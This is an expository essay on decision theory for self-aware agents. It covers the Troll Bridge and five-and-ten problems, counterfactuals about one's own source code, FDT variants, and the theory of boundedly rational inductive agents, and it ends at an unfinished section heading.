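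Suppose an evidential agent gives probability zero to anything it can disprove. It crosses if its probability of crossing is zero, a form of the chicken rule. Otherwise it chooses the act with the higher expected utility, and stays if the two are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will blow up when it crosses, crossing seems to be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

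But if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, the agent expects less from crossing than from staying, so it can cross only because of the chicken rule, in which case the troll blows up the bridge. Again, the statement that crossing leads to −10 is true if it is provable, so it is provable. The agent therefore assigns a probability of 1 to an explosion if it crosses. It refuses to cross however confident it was in its own logic, and would still refuse if the explosion reduced its utility by only a millionth of a unit.

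Demski compares this to the smoking lesion, with inconsistent logic in place of the lesion. The agent avoids crossing as if that would keep its logic sound. One reader replied that this reasoning is sane, because an agent that can cross only if its logic has failed should not cross. Demski answers with an example from chess. A player who dismisses a move because only a madman would make it, before working out what it leads to, may miss a good move only because she never makes it. This seems right as a general principle, and it undermines the agent's certainty that the bridge is unsafe, though it does not prove that the bridge is safe.

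Random exploration fails for the same reason as the chicken rule, because both sometimes make the agent choose an act for some reason other than that it looks best. If the troll punishes exploratory crossings, the proof still holds. Demski describes an agent that crosses safely many times, then discovers the proof and never crosses again.

### Conditional probability as a basic quantity

In a 2020 reply to Taylor, Demski claimed that an evidential agent can escape both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge if it treats conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. He gave no argument there, but *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* sketches one, based on bets that the bookmaker refunds if their condition is not met.

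Suppose someone bets that the bridge will explode, on condition that the agent crosses. Ordinarily, a proof that crossing leads to an explosion makes this bet impossible to lose, so its price rises to the full payout and the conditional probability rises to 1. Demski wants a kind of bet whose price need not change because of such a proof, as long as actual crossings end well. The agent might then cross despite a proof that crossing leads to −10, because the prices favoured it, and the troll would have no reason to blow up the bridge. A proof that crossing leads to −10 would no longer be enough to make that statement true, so Löb's theorem would not apply.

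This would block the proof, but Demski has not constructed such bets, and he thinks the agent would probably still need the chicken rule. The usual argument for treating conditional probabilities as basic does not support him either. Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that the ratio formula fails when the condition's probability is zero, infinitesimal, vague or missing. But an agent at the bridge can give crossing an ordinary positive probability, so the ratio is defined. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, calls the formula the basic mathematical fact about conditional probability wherever the ratio is defined. Demski would have to reject the formula even there, and he recognises that this is more radical than what most philosophers have proposed.

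### Why a program cannot simply assume A1

A1 protects Bob from believing false conditionals about his acts because nothing in his picture of the environment determines which tap he turns on. For each tap, he can consider possible a world in which he turns it on and the plumbing determines what comes out. That world is a counterexample to any false conditional about turning on that tap.

If an agent knows its own program, that program is one of the facts about its environment, and it logically allows only one act. If the agent simply assumed that it might do something else, it would have to ignore its program or believe a contradiction. It can remain ignorant of its choice until it does the calculation, but in the five-and-ten problem it learns its choice through the same search it uses to compare its options.

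The chicken rule ensures that no proof in PA rules out any act, and in that sense the agent satisfies A1 without assuming it. But Bob also relies on independence, meaning that he considers the same plumbing possible whichever tap he turns on. The proof-based agent at the bridge does not assume this independence, because it has proved that it crosses only if PA is inconsistent. If it could treat the consistency of PA as independent of its act, it could weigh the risk and cross. But an agent that assumed independence everywhere, as Bonanno's does, would also treat its twin's choice as independent of its own, and so would defect.

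## Supposing that one is a different agent or has different source code

A program that knows its own code cannot consistently suppose that this code returns anything other than what it does return, but it can suppose that it has different code. For example, if its function returns "one box", that same function cannot return "both boxes". The program can still suppose "I have a function that returns 'both boxes'", which is false of it but true of many other possible agents. Several writers have suggested evaluating acts by such suppositions. Because they are coherent, ordinary probabilities apply to them. But the agent must then decide which other agent to imagine being, and how much of the world to change so that this other agent could exist in it.

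### Being the kind of agent who chooses an act

Schwarz asks why the supposition in FDT could not be "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This supposition is contingent, because some possible agents choose A. Those agents may not follow FDT, but he does not see why that would matter. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an FDT agent is certain she follows FDT, and they hold this fixed under every supposition. Schwarz guesses that they have a reason but finds none in their paper. He adds that FDT closely resembles two earlier proposals, Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory" and the one in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*.

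Yudkowsky and Soares rejected a similar variant, in which the agent copies whichever other function would serve her best, because the predictor studied the function she actually has. That objection works if she imagines switching functions after the predictor has studied her. If she instead imagines having been a two-boxer all along, the predictor would have studied a two-boxer and left the box empty, by ordinary cause and effect.

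The imagined change must therefore come before the prediction, but not too early. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion helps determine what kind of agent she is. If she imagines a past in which she lacks the lesion and so abstains, abstaining looks much better than smoking. To get FDT's verdicts in both problems, she must imagine her disposition changed but its causes unchanged.

On this reading, the proposal is close to a causal theory that intervenes on the agent's policy instead of her act. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) compares such a theory with FDT. An updateless causal agent one-boxes because the prediction is causally downstream of her policy. She does not cooperate with her twin, because the twin's policy is not downstream of hers. It would be if someone had made the twin by copying her, since a different original would have produced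 a different copy. An FDT agent cooperates in either case, because she supposes that every instance of her function changes at once. The paper notes that one can often imagine such a change, for example by supposing that all existing instances of an agent's source code had compiled differently, but that nobody has formalised it well enough to determine its consequences by experiment.

In Schwarz's own case against FDT, the agent has children and is miserable because her father ran the same function. If she supposes only that *she* is the kind of agent who has no children, her father's choice stays the same and she avoids the misery. But her father is in effect an earlier twin, so the supposition that gives a better answer here also stops her from cooperating with a twin who came to run her program independently.

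The new supposition also does not change FDT's least intuitive verdicts. Someone who supposes she is the kind of agent who takes the left box in Bomb will conclude that there is almost certainly no bomb, provided she still sets aside what she can see. If she supposes that she refuses blackmail, she is mostly considering situations where nobody blackmails her. Schwarz complains that FDT here evaluates an act by looking at scenarios in which the agent does not perform it, but his substitute would do the same. He offers it to repair the theory's formulation, not to defend these verdicts.

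### Whichever function I have

Kocurek bases a similar proposal on an ambiguity in the phrase "my decision algorithm". Suppose the winning number in a raffle is 7, and someone asks whether the winning number could have been even. If the question is about 7 itself, the answer is no, because 7 is odd in every possible world. If it is about whichever number wins, the answer is yes. Philosophers call the first reading *de re* (about the thing) and the second *de dicto* (about the description).

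Yudkowsky and Soares read "my decision function" *de re*, as the function the agent actually has. Read *de dicto*, the phrase refers to whichever function the agent has in the world under consideration, so "My decision function returns 'both boxes'" is a contingent claim, true in worlds where the agent has a two-boxing function.

Kocurek holds that the *de dicto* reading is arguably enough for the verdicts that FDT's supporters want, since the agent still one-boxes and still smokes. He also applies it to Death in Damascus, a case from Gibbard and Harper. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He works from a book, written in advance, that lists where each person will die. She can stay and have a peaceful evening, or flee to Aleppo and arrive exhausted. A causal agent has no stable answer, because the more confident she is that she will stay, the better fleeing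 looks, and the more confident she is that she will flee, the better staying looks. Under the *de dicto* reading, she supposes that her algorithm, whichever it is, outputs "flee", and in that case the book lists Aleppo. Fleeing would not save her, so she stays and has the peaceful evening. Kocurek does not discuss the twins, where the reading has the same difficulty as Schwarz's.

The *de dicto* reading also suits people better, because few of us know which function describes how we decide. That uncertainty ought to affect our expected utilities, but a supposition about one particular function leaves it out.

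The two readings differ unless the agent meets a condition that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. She must be certain that she would still have her actual function if her function, whichever it was, favoured a given act, and also if her actual function favoured it. When a one-boxer who meets this condition supposes that she decides to take both boxes, she remains certain that she is running the function that in fact selects one box, so she has to suppose that this function selects two. Given a few modest further assumptions, the *de dicto* reading then yields the same probabilities as the *de re* one, and the agent must again suppose something impossible. The condition violates Daniel Nolan's principle that any possible world is nearer to ours than any impossible one.

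People rarely meet the condition. Someone who asks what would have happened if she had chosen differently normally allows that she would have been thinking differently. Kocurek mentions some exceptions: a person who has learned her algorithm from years of therapy or invasive brain scans, and a decision theorist so convinced of a theory that she is certain she would follow it whatever it recommended. He thinks the condition may be more reasonable for artificial agents with access to their own source code, the kind of agent FDT was originally developed for.

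I doubt that access to the code is enough, though, and the reason does not depend on anything about machines.

An agent's knowledge of which program it runs is a belief about the actual world, whereas Counterfactual Robustness concerns what the agent believes under a supposition. Ana can know that she took her umbrella and still suppose that she left it at home. An agent can likewise know that its code is "A" and suppose that its code was something else.

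### A robot that reads its own code

In Jessica Taylor's second alternative to logical counterfactuals, which she calls *policy-dependent source code*, the agent supposes that it has different source code. A robot learns that its source code is "A". It believes that it can take act X or act Y, and it takes X. Later it simulates "A" on the observations it had at the time, and the simulation returns X. The robot wants to keep believing that it could have taken Y, but a world where "A" returns Y on those observations is incoherent.

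Taylor thinks the robot has asked the wrong question. Source code implements a policy, and a program can implement only one, though many programs can implement the same one. If the robot's policy had been to take Y on seeing "A", its code would have been something other than "A", say "B", and it would have seen "B" when it inspected itself.

Oddly, supposing that the robot's policy is to take Y on seeing "A" does not settle whether it takes Y, because under that policy it never sees "A". Its action depends on how the policy responds to "B". If the policy is to take Y on seeing "A" and X on seeing anything else, the robot takes X. The robot therefore has to evaluate whole policies, and Taylor thinks the idea fits naturally with updateless decision theory.

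This approach also has to give up the common assumption that an agent's observations can depend only on its earlier acts. In the standard model, those acts affect a hidden state of the world, which affects what the agent observes next. Here, what the robot sees when it inspects its code depends on what it would do after seeing it. Transparent Newcomb has the same structure, and Taylor compares learning that one's code is "A" to learning that a predictor expects whatever "A" returns. She accepts that this makes problems harder to analyse, and suggests looking for classes of environment where the simpler assumption is safe.

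In return, the robot avoids the five-and-ten problem. The misleading proof in that problem depends on what the agent's actual program returns, so it doesn't apply when the robot evaluates the other act by supposing that it has different code. Taylor therefore thinks the robot doesn't need the chicken rule.

Abram Demski objected that the proposal only moves the contradiction further back, because the robot having code "B" conflicts with the fact that its programmers wrote "A". Taylor replied that on seeing "B" the robot should expect to learn that its programmers wrote "B", and that something earlier had led them to. Tracing these changes back eventually leads to different initial conditions, laws or random events. Gallow points out that on standard theories of counterfactuals, any different choice in a deterministic world already requires different laws or a different beginning, so this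 result is less extravagant than it may sound.

### The lucky world

Demski's more serious objection is that the world Taylor's robot supposes may have to differ a great deal from the real one. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) makes the general point that everything in the real world led to the actual act, so a world with another act must differ from it somewhere. The paper says that evidential theory requires the most change, causal theory the least, and functional theory something in between.

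Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly. Going left always pays 10 and going right always pays 5, and the agent has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it must imagine having a program that goes right despite all that experience. The most probable worlds containing such a program may not resemble ours. For example, long runs of five-and-ten problems might be very rare in those worlds, and going right might usually pay 100. The agent would then go right and get 5 instead of 10.

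Demski gives a more detailed version. For each number N, suppose there is a program that works like the agent's, except that after at least N turns it goes right if it has gone right on at most 1/N of them. Suppose also that one in ten of the worlds that produce such programs offers far more than the real world can. By about N = 10, the agent should expect to find one of these programs in such a world. Whenever the agent has gone left more than 90% of the time, that program's exception applies, and going right looks excellent. The agent then goes right until it has gone left less than 90% of the time, and repeats this whenever it passes 90% again. It averages about 9.5 a turn instead of 10, and it never learns better, because going left would only show that it does not live in that better world. Demski admits that the argument is loose, since Taylor had not specified a decision procedure.

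Taylor answered that the alternatives are stranger. Imagine an agent that thinks of itself as maximising a quantity U, which is higher the more often the agent goes left. If the agent supposes that it goes right, it can conclude that going right maximises U, that it is really maximising something else, or that it is not a maximiser at all. A logical counterfactual requires the first conclusion, which is the hardest to imagine. An agent that forms a policy of going right on the hundredth turn should expect to discover that its code is not that of a pure maximiser of U.

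This is a good reply to someone who doubts that the agent would have other code, but Demski's worry was about relevance. A strange world may best explain why an agent would go right and still be a poor guide to what this agent would earn by going right. The evidential agent that feared cosmic rays made the same mistake when it turned down $100. Taylor compared the example to the smoking lesion and expected her proposal to have much in common with EDT, because both treat the kind of agent one is as a consequence of one's policy. After this exchange, Demski found the approach more plausible but still expected it to fail on his example.

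### Which other program?

A reader of Taylor's proposal suggested keeping the imagined world close to the real one by having the agent suppose that its code is exactly like "A" except that it returns Y in this situation. In Demski's example, the altered program goes right once, in an otherwise familiar world, and gets 5, so the agent goes left. Taylor accepted this as one version of her idea. But she had also remarked that inserting special cases into one's code is a "stupid" way to change an act, and that a troll at a bridge could punish it. The altered program crosses because someone added a line telling it to, which is the sort of bad reason the troll looks for.

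Taylor concedes that nothing in the proposal determines which other program the agent would have had. She thinks this does not matter in most decision problems. For instance, if the predictor is accurate, every program that takes both boxes finds the opaque one empty. It matters when the predictor is cruder. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box whenever the agent's code contains a certain routine, and the agent's actual code contains that routine and takes one box, for $1,000,000. The expected payoff of taking both boxes then depends on what proportion of the alternative two-boxing programs also contain the routine.

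Both boxes: r × $1,001,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000 = r × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The agent should take both boxes if r is above 0.999 and one box if r is lower. If the alternative is the agent's own program with one line changed somewhere else, r is 1. If the alternatives are all the two-boxing programs that somebody might have written, r could have almost any value.

Taylor argued that logical counterfactuals face an obstacle in principle, because they are incoherent, and that policy-dependent source code does not. She never presented it as a finished theory, and she has since said that it works less well than she thought when she proposed it.

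### Listing the worlds

The 2018 essay *Decisions are not about changing the world* also compares different kinds of agent, but it does not ask what a particular agent would have been like. It holds that physics does not allow an agent to change the world by deciding, and that making a decision means discovering which of several possible worlds one lives in. The essay therefore lists the worlds that contain each kind of agent, with their probabilities and utilities, and compares how the agents fare.

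With a perfect predictor, Newcomb's problem has two possible worlds, one with a rich one-boxer and one with a poor two-boxer. The twins also have two, worth $1,000,000 and $1,000 to each of them, because agents who reason identically never act differently. Transparent Newcomb has the same two worlds as the original problem, since an agent who would take both boxes on seeing them full will hardly ever see them full. For XOR blackmail, the essay counts the worlds that are possible before the letter arrives, so refusing to pay does better, as it does for an updateless evidential agent. The count includes a world that is easy to overlook, in which the payer has termites and receives no letter.

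These answers mostly match FDT's, and they don't require graphs or impossible suppositions. But the probabilities have to come from outside the list. The essay finds that smokers do better in the smoking lesion problem, assuming that people without the lesion get nothing from smoking. With the usual figures, this is true only if the lesion is at most about a tenth of a percentage point more common among smokers than among abstainers. Because the lesion makes people love smoking, one would expect a far larger difference, and an evidential agent who used that larger difference would abstain. To reach the essay's verdict, one has to give the lesion nearly the same probability in both groups, as a causal theorist does by intervening.

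It is also not always clear what belongs on the list. The essay discusses an absent-minded driver who passes two intersections that he cannot tell apart. Leaving the road at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The essay lists three worlds, one for each destination. A driver who follows a deterministic rule cannot reach the best one, because he would have to act differently at two intersections that look the same to him. If he drives on with probability c at each intersection, his expected payoff is 4c(1 − c) + c², which is highest, at 4/3, when c = 2/3. A list of destinations does not include this option, and a list of kinds of driver has to include those who choose at random.

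The choice of starting point matters even more. For Parfit's hitchhiker, the essay counts worlds from before the ride, so agents who pay do better. In a discussion of the essay, its author called counterfactual mugging trivial and said that an agent who refuses to pay lives in the world with higher utility. That is true if one counts only the worlds where the coin has landed tails. If one counts worlds from before the toss, the agent who pays does better by $4,950 on average. The method does not explain why one should start before the ride in the first problem but after the toss in the second.

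The author replied to such complaints that he was not proposing a decision theory, only observing which worlds have what utility. The 2025 essay *a philosophical kernel biting analytic bullets* takes a similar position and cites the earlier one. It calls it "somewhat dubious" to explain what an agent could have done by changing the agent's physical configuration, which counts against Taylor's robot. It also rejects causal and logical counterfactuals. That leaves either EDT or the view that there is in general no fact about which act would best achieve a given agent's goal. One can still observe that people with certain decision-making habits tend to succeed in business, but the essay does not assume that such observations amount to advice for the person deciding.

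A small game shows how much the two suppositions differ. Each of two players picks 0 or 1. Picking 1 lowers that player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's. The first player gains 9 if the second picks 1, and the second gains 10 if the first picks 1.

| | Second player picks 0 | Second player picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First player picks 0 | 0, 0 | 9, −1 |
| First player picks 1 | −1, 10 | 8, 9 |

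The players want different things, so neither is an exact copy of the other, and none of the four worlds can be ruled out. An onlooker who knew how the players reason could say which world is likely. A player who tries to work this out has to model the other player, who is modelling her. If each simulates the other in full, neither ever finishes.

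## Learning only from the rewards of acts actually taken

Players who cannot finish modelling each other can still see the results of their choices. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) bases a theory of choice on these results. Its agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each round, it sees a finite set of options, takes one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory defines no reward for the options the agent doesn't take, so there is no fact about what reward they would have given.

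### A problem with no consistent optimal choice

Standard theories of rational choice assume *logical omniscience*, meaning that the agent knows every logical and mathematical truth, including what its own program returns. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the trouble this causes with the Simplified Adversarial Offer. In this problem, the agent can take a sure option that pays 1/2 or a risky one. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses the sure option, and 0 otherwise.

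No deterministic, omniscient agent can always take the option with the highest value. The risky option is worth 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure option and 0 if it chooses the risky one. The sure option's value is between these, so whichever option the agent takes, it knows that the other is worth more.

Yet the problem does not seem hard, since everyone who takes the sure option gets 1/2 and everyone who takes the risky one gets nothing. The risky option is worth 1 only when the agent does not take it, so nobody receives that reward. If untaken options have no defined reward, the contradiction disappears.

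The standard theory assumes omniscience, which also makes it useless for problems that are merely too hard to calculate. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. Under the standard theory, the agent should work out the digit and take the larger reward. No real agent can do this, and one that cannot predict the digit better than chance should presumably take the 0.6.

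### Selling boxes to a causal agent

The simplified problem is based on an argument against CDT in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021). A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. A box he buys contains money only if she was wrong, so buying has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and an evidential agent buys neither box.

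A causal agent treats the contents of the boxes as fixed. Let p₁ be his probability that the predictor predicted he would buy box 1, p₂ that she predicted he would buy box 2, and p₀ that she predicted he would buy neither.

P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

The two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 1/2 or more. Buying that box looks worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he updates on his purchase and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

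The buyer could have walked away without losing anything, so causal theorists cannot defend him as they can defend the two-boxer in Newcomb's problem, by saying that he never had a chance at the million. Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday for a sale on Tuesday, and on Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The causal agent treats his Tuesday choice like any other future event and expects it to cost him $0.25. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

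The seller does not need to predict very well. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put in $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer then expects to gain at least $0.05 by buying one of the boxes, while the seller expects to make about $0.05 on the sale. People are often at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

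A buyer who tossed a coin that the seller cannot predict would find money half the time. But a causal agent never strictly prefers tossing the coin to taking the better-looking box, and a seller who sees him toss it could empty both boxes. Ratifiability does not help, because none of his three options still looks best once he assumes he has chosen it. A more promising repair has him judge each option by whichever of several probability distributions is least favourable to it. He then declines both of the seller's boxes, while still taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

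Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that CDT recommends buying. In the version of CDT he prefers, an act must maximise expected utility under the agent's probabilities at the moment of choice, after any deliberation has changed them. A buyer about to take box 1 thinks box 2 is probably the full one, so he can't settle on box 1. For similar reasons he can't settle on box 2 or on leaving. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday.

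This protects CDT from the charge that it recommends a loss. But if the seller can foresee how the indecision ends, Schwarz agrees that no choice is stable, and says only that declining seems intuitively better than buying. The seller can always foresee this when the buyer is a deterministic program whose code the seller has read.

### Estimates, promises and tests

An agent that meets the standard of Oesterheld and colleagues is a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA. In each round t it makes a choice and also states an estimate eₜ of the reward it will get. The actual reward is rₜ. The estimates must not be too high on average in the long run:

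(1/T) · Σₜ (eₜ − rₜ) ≤ 0 in the limit, as the number of rounds T grows

The other requirement concerns *hypotheses*, which are rules that recommend an option in each round and attach a number to it, called the promise. The requirement covers every hypothesis in some class, such as all those computable within a given time limit. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in any round where the promise is higher than the agent's own estimate.

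To justify its rejections, the agent needs a *test set*, a set of rounds in which it did what the hypothesis recommended. The record of the hypothesis compares the rewards in those rounds with the promises:

record(T) = Σ (rₜ − promiseₜ), summed over the tested rounds up to T

The agent *covers* a hypothesis if the agent rejects it only finitely many times, or if the record falls without bound over the rounds in which the agent rejects it. A BRIA does not overestimate and covers every hypothesis in its class.

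Either requirement alone would be trivial to meet. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, but it rejects every hypothesis with a positive promise, and it may have no grounds to. If it always estimates 1 instead, it never rejects a hypothesis, since no promise can exceed 1, but it overestimates unless it earns 1.

When the Simplified Adversarial Offer is repeated forever, one hypothesis always recommends the sure option and promises 1/2. The sure option pays exactly that, so the hypothesis's record is zero on any test set and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 1/2. Because the agent does not overestimate, it must earn at least 1/2 on average. The risky option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent takes the sure option in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

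Another hypothesis recommends the risky option and promises a reward of 1. An agent with an estimate of 1/2 keeps rejecting this hypothesis, so it has to keep testing it indefinitely, though the tests can become arbitrarily rare. Each test lowers the hypothesis's record by 1.

Compulsory testing also deals with the five-and-ten problem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes how that problem reappears for an agent that relies on a logical inductor, whose probabilities are the prices in a market of betting programs. A rich trader bets, on condition that the agent takes the $10 note, that it will be worth less than the $5 note. The agent believes the price and takes the $5, which voids the bet, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. A BRIA that kept taking the $5 would be rejecting the hypothesis "take the $10, and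 get $10". It would have to test this hypothesis, the test would yield the promised $10, and the agent would then have to raise its estimate and earn the $10.

Without promises, an agent that repeats whichever rule has brought the highest average reward so far can settle on the worse rule. Suppose half the rounds offer a choice between 0.3 and 0.4, and half a choice between 0.6 and 0.9. The agent tests "take the larger number" only in the poor rounds, where it earns 0.4, and "take the smaller number" only in the rich ones, where it earns 0.6. The worse rule then has the better average. The better rule can instead promise 0.4 in poor rounds and 0.9 in rich ones, and the agent receives the promised reward whenever it tests that rule. Testing at random would also remove the bias, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not want rationality to depend on a source of randomness that the environment cannot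 predict.

### Betting on distant digits of π

In each round t, the agent can take a known amount xₜ or bet on the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. The agent cannot predict these digits better than chance.

The hypothesis "take xₜ, and get xₜ" always keeps its promise, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least xₜ. This alone doesn't make it bet sensibly, since it could take xₜ every time. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2, say 0.49. The agent cannot pick out the rounds in which the digit is 0, so its tests of this hypothesis pay 1/2 on average. The record rises by about 0.01 per test, and the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. The same is true for 0.499 and for any other promise below 1/2. (The promise has to be slightly below 1/2 because the record of an exactly fair bet drifts up and down, and the agent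 could reject the hypothesis whenever the record happened to be very low.)

In the limit, then, the agent estimates at least the larger of 1/2 and xₜ, and must earn that much on average. It can do so only by betting on the digit when xₜ is below 1/2 and taking xₜ when it is above. The agent thus treats a fixed mathematical fact as a fair coin, without imagining that the digit could have been different. The argument assumes that these digits look random to anyone with limited computing power. This seems to be true, but nobody had proved it when the paper appeared.

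### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that BRIAs exist by building one. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero. In each round's auction, every hypothesis bids the lower of its promise and its account balance. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

A hypothesis that promises more reward than the agent receives loses money, and soon cannot bid enough to win. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(n · i²) in round n for hypothesis number i. Each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, so even a discredited one can eventually afford another test. But the total paid out per round shrinks towards zero. Because the allowances limit how much the agent can overestimate in total, its average overestimation also shrinks to zero.

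The construction needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers, and no construction can avoid this. If the agent were as easy to compute as the hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice in each round, recommend a different act and predict a reward of 1 for it. The agent would repeatedly reject that hypothesis without ever testing it.

### Guaranteed rewards and Newcomb's problem

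The reasoning about the sure option generalises. Suppose that in every round t the agent can easily calculate a number Lₜ and identify an option that pays at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent's long-run average reward is then at least the average of Lₜ. Nobody can therefore keep extracting money from a BRIA that can always walk away. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for an option with random rewards. If its expected reward in round t is μₜ, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of μₜ. This covers ordinary lotteries and sequences that are fixed but unpredictable to the agent, like the digits of π.

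The guarantee concerns only the rewards an option yields in rounds where the agent takes it. In a repeated Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, taking one box pays $1,000,000 whenever the agent does it. (The dollar amounts have to be scaled down to fit between 0 and 1.) The agent must therefore average at least $1,000,000, and learns to take one box. A hypothesis could recommend taking both boxes and predict a reward of $1,001,000, because the million is supposedly already there. But whenever the agent tests this hypothesis by taking both boxes, the predictor has foreseen it, so the agent gets $1,000.

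BRIAs generally agree with EDT because their records measure how well things go when they perform an act, including any part of the outcome that the act does not cause. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows that a simpler learner also ends up following EDT if it faces a series of Newcomb-like problems and repeats whatever was followed by high rewards in similar problems. Unlike a textbook evidential agent, a BRIA does not begin with conditional probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues say they know of no formal account in the philosophical literature of where those probabilities should come from in Newcomb-like problems.

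A BRIA also shares EDT's less attractive verdicts. If it repeatedly receives the letter in XOR blackmail, it learns to pay, because the larger loss always follows a refusal.

Some agents that learn from rewards take both boxes. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study common learning algorithms that estimate the value of each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the agent takes one box, but not what it will do this time. Taking one box pays 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing, and taking both always pays 5 more. The agent earns 5 + 5p on average, so it does best by always taking one box. But whatever p is, the learner finds that taking both pays 5 more. If it settles on any policy, it settles on two-boxing and earns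 5 a round instead of 10. Bell and colleagues prove more generally that these algorithms can settle only on ratifiable policies.

The same kind of predictor would be a problem for a BRIA, as it is for an agent that explores at random. If the predictor cannot foresee the BRIA's tests, taking both boxes in those tests yields the reward promised by the hypothesis that recommends it, so a BRIA that usually takes one box can no longer justify rejecting that hypothesis. A BRIA avoids this in the standard problem because the predictor foresees everything the BRIA does.

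Researchers usually judge learners by *regret*, the gap between what a learner earned and what an alternative would have earned. Calculating it requires knowing the rewards of options the learner didn't take. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a deterministic agent has a regret of 1/2 in every round whatever it does. An agent that can randomise unpredictably can bring its regret down to zero in the long run, but minimising regret isn't always desirable. In one version of Newcomb's problem from Oesterheld and colleagues, a committed one-boxer earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because taking both boxes would have paid 1. A committed two-boxer has no regret but earns only 0.25, the lowest possible amount.

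### Two learners in a prisoner's dilemma

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a *folk theorem*, game theorists' term for a result that allows a very wide range of outcomes, for two BRIAs that play a game against each other in every round. In the long run, each agent averages at least its *maximin* payoff, which is the most it can guarantee itself with a fixed choice, whatever the other player does. Conversely, for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, there is a pair of BRIAs whose choice frequencies converge to that pattern or to one arbitrarily close to it.

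In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, two BRIAs can learn to cooperate almost all the time, because mutual cooperation pays each player $1,000,000 and defecting guarantees only $1,000. This is more surprising than cooperation in ordinary folk theorems for repeated games, where players cooperate to avoid retaliation in later rounds, because BRIAs consider only the present round.

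In the proof, both agents fix their estimates at, say, $900,000 and cooperate in most rounds. Occasionally, a shared random signal makes one agent test rival hypotheses while the other defects. Testing a hypothesis that predicts $1,001,000 for defecting therefore yields only $1,000, and the hypothesis's record falls without bound. If the other agent cooperated during the tests, the prediction would be correct and the cooperation could not last.

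The theorem therefore shows that agents designed to coordinate their tests can cooperate. It does not predict that two BRIAs built separately, for example by the auction method, will cooperate. It also allows a pair that cooperates in one round out of a hundred and defects in the rest, since each then averages $10,990. However, two deterministic BRIAs that are exact copies and receive the same inputs always act alike, so each gets $1,000,000 whenever it cooperates. The result about guaranteed rewards then implies that they learn to cooperate.

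### One-off, far-sighted and urgent decisions

All these results are about the long run. The criterion sets no limit on how long a BRIA takes to learn, so it may choose badly for its first million rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say what odds to accept today on an unproved conjecture, and argue that no theory could do this in general. The criterion also gives no guidance on a decision that arises only once and resembles nothing the agent has faced before, as in MacAskill's Bomb case.

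A BRIA is designed to learn to take whichever option gives the highest reward in the current round, even if this makes every later problem worse. In the auction, the hypothesis that wins a round receives that round's whole reward, so a hypothesis gets nothing for the first step of a plan whose reward comes in a later round.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a BRIA learns to take both boxes whenever it sees that both are full, as causal and evidential agents do. A predictor who foresees this will rarely fill both.

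Testing is also risky. As long as some hypothesis predicts a higher reward than the agent's estimate, the agent has to keep trying what it recommends, however badly earlier trials went. This is harmless in the model because rewards never fall below 0 and there is always another round, so a single bad choice doesn't affect the long-run average. If a test could destroy the agent, the agent would need a reason to avoid it, and it could not learn that reason from experience.

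## Agents that predict their own acts along with everyone else's

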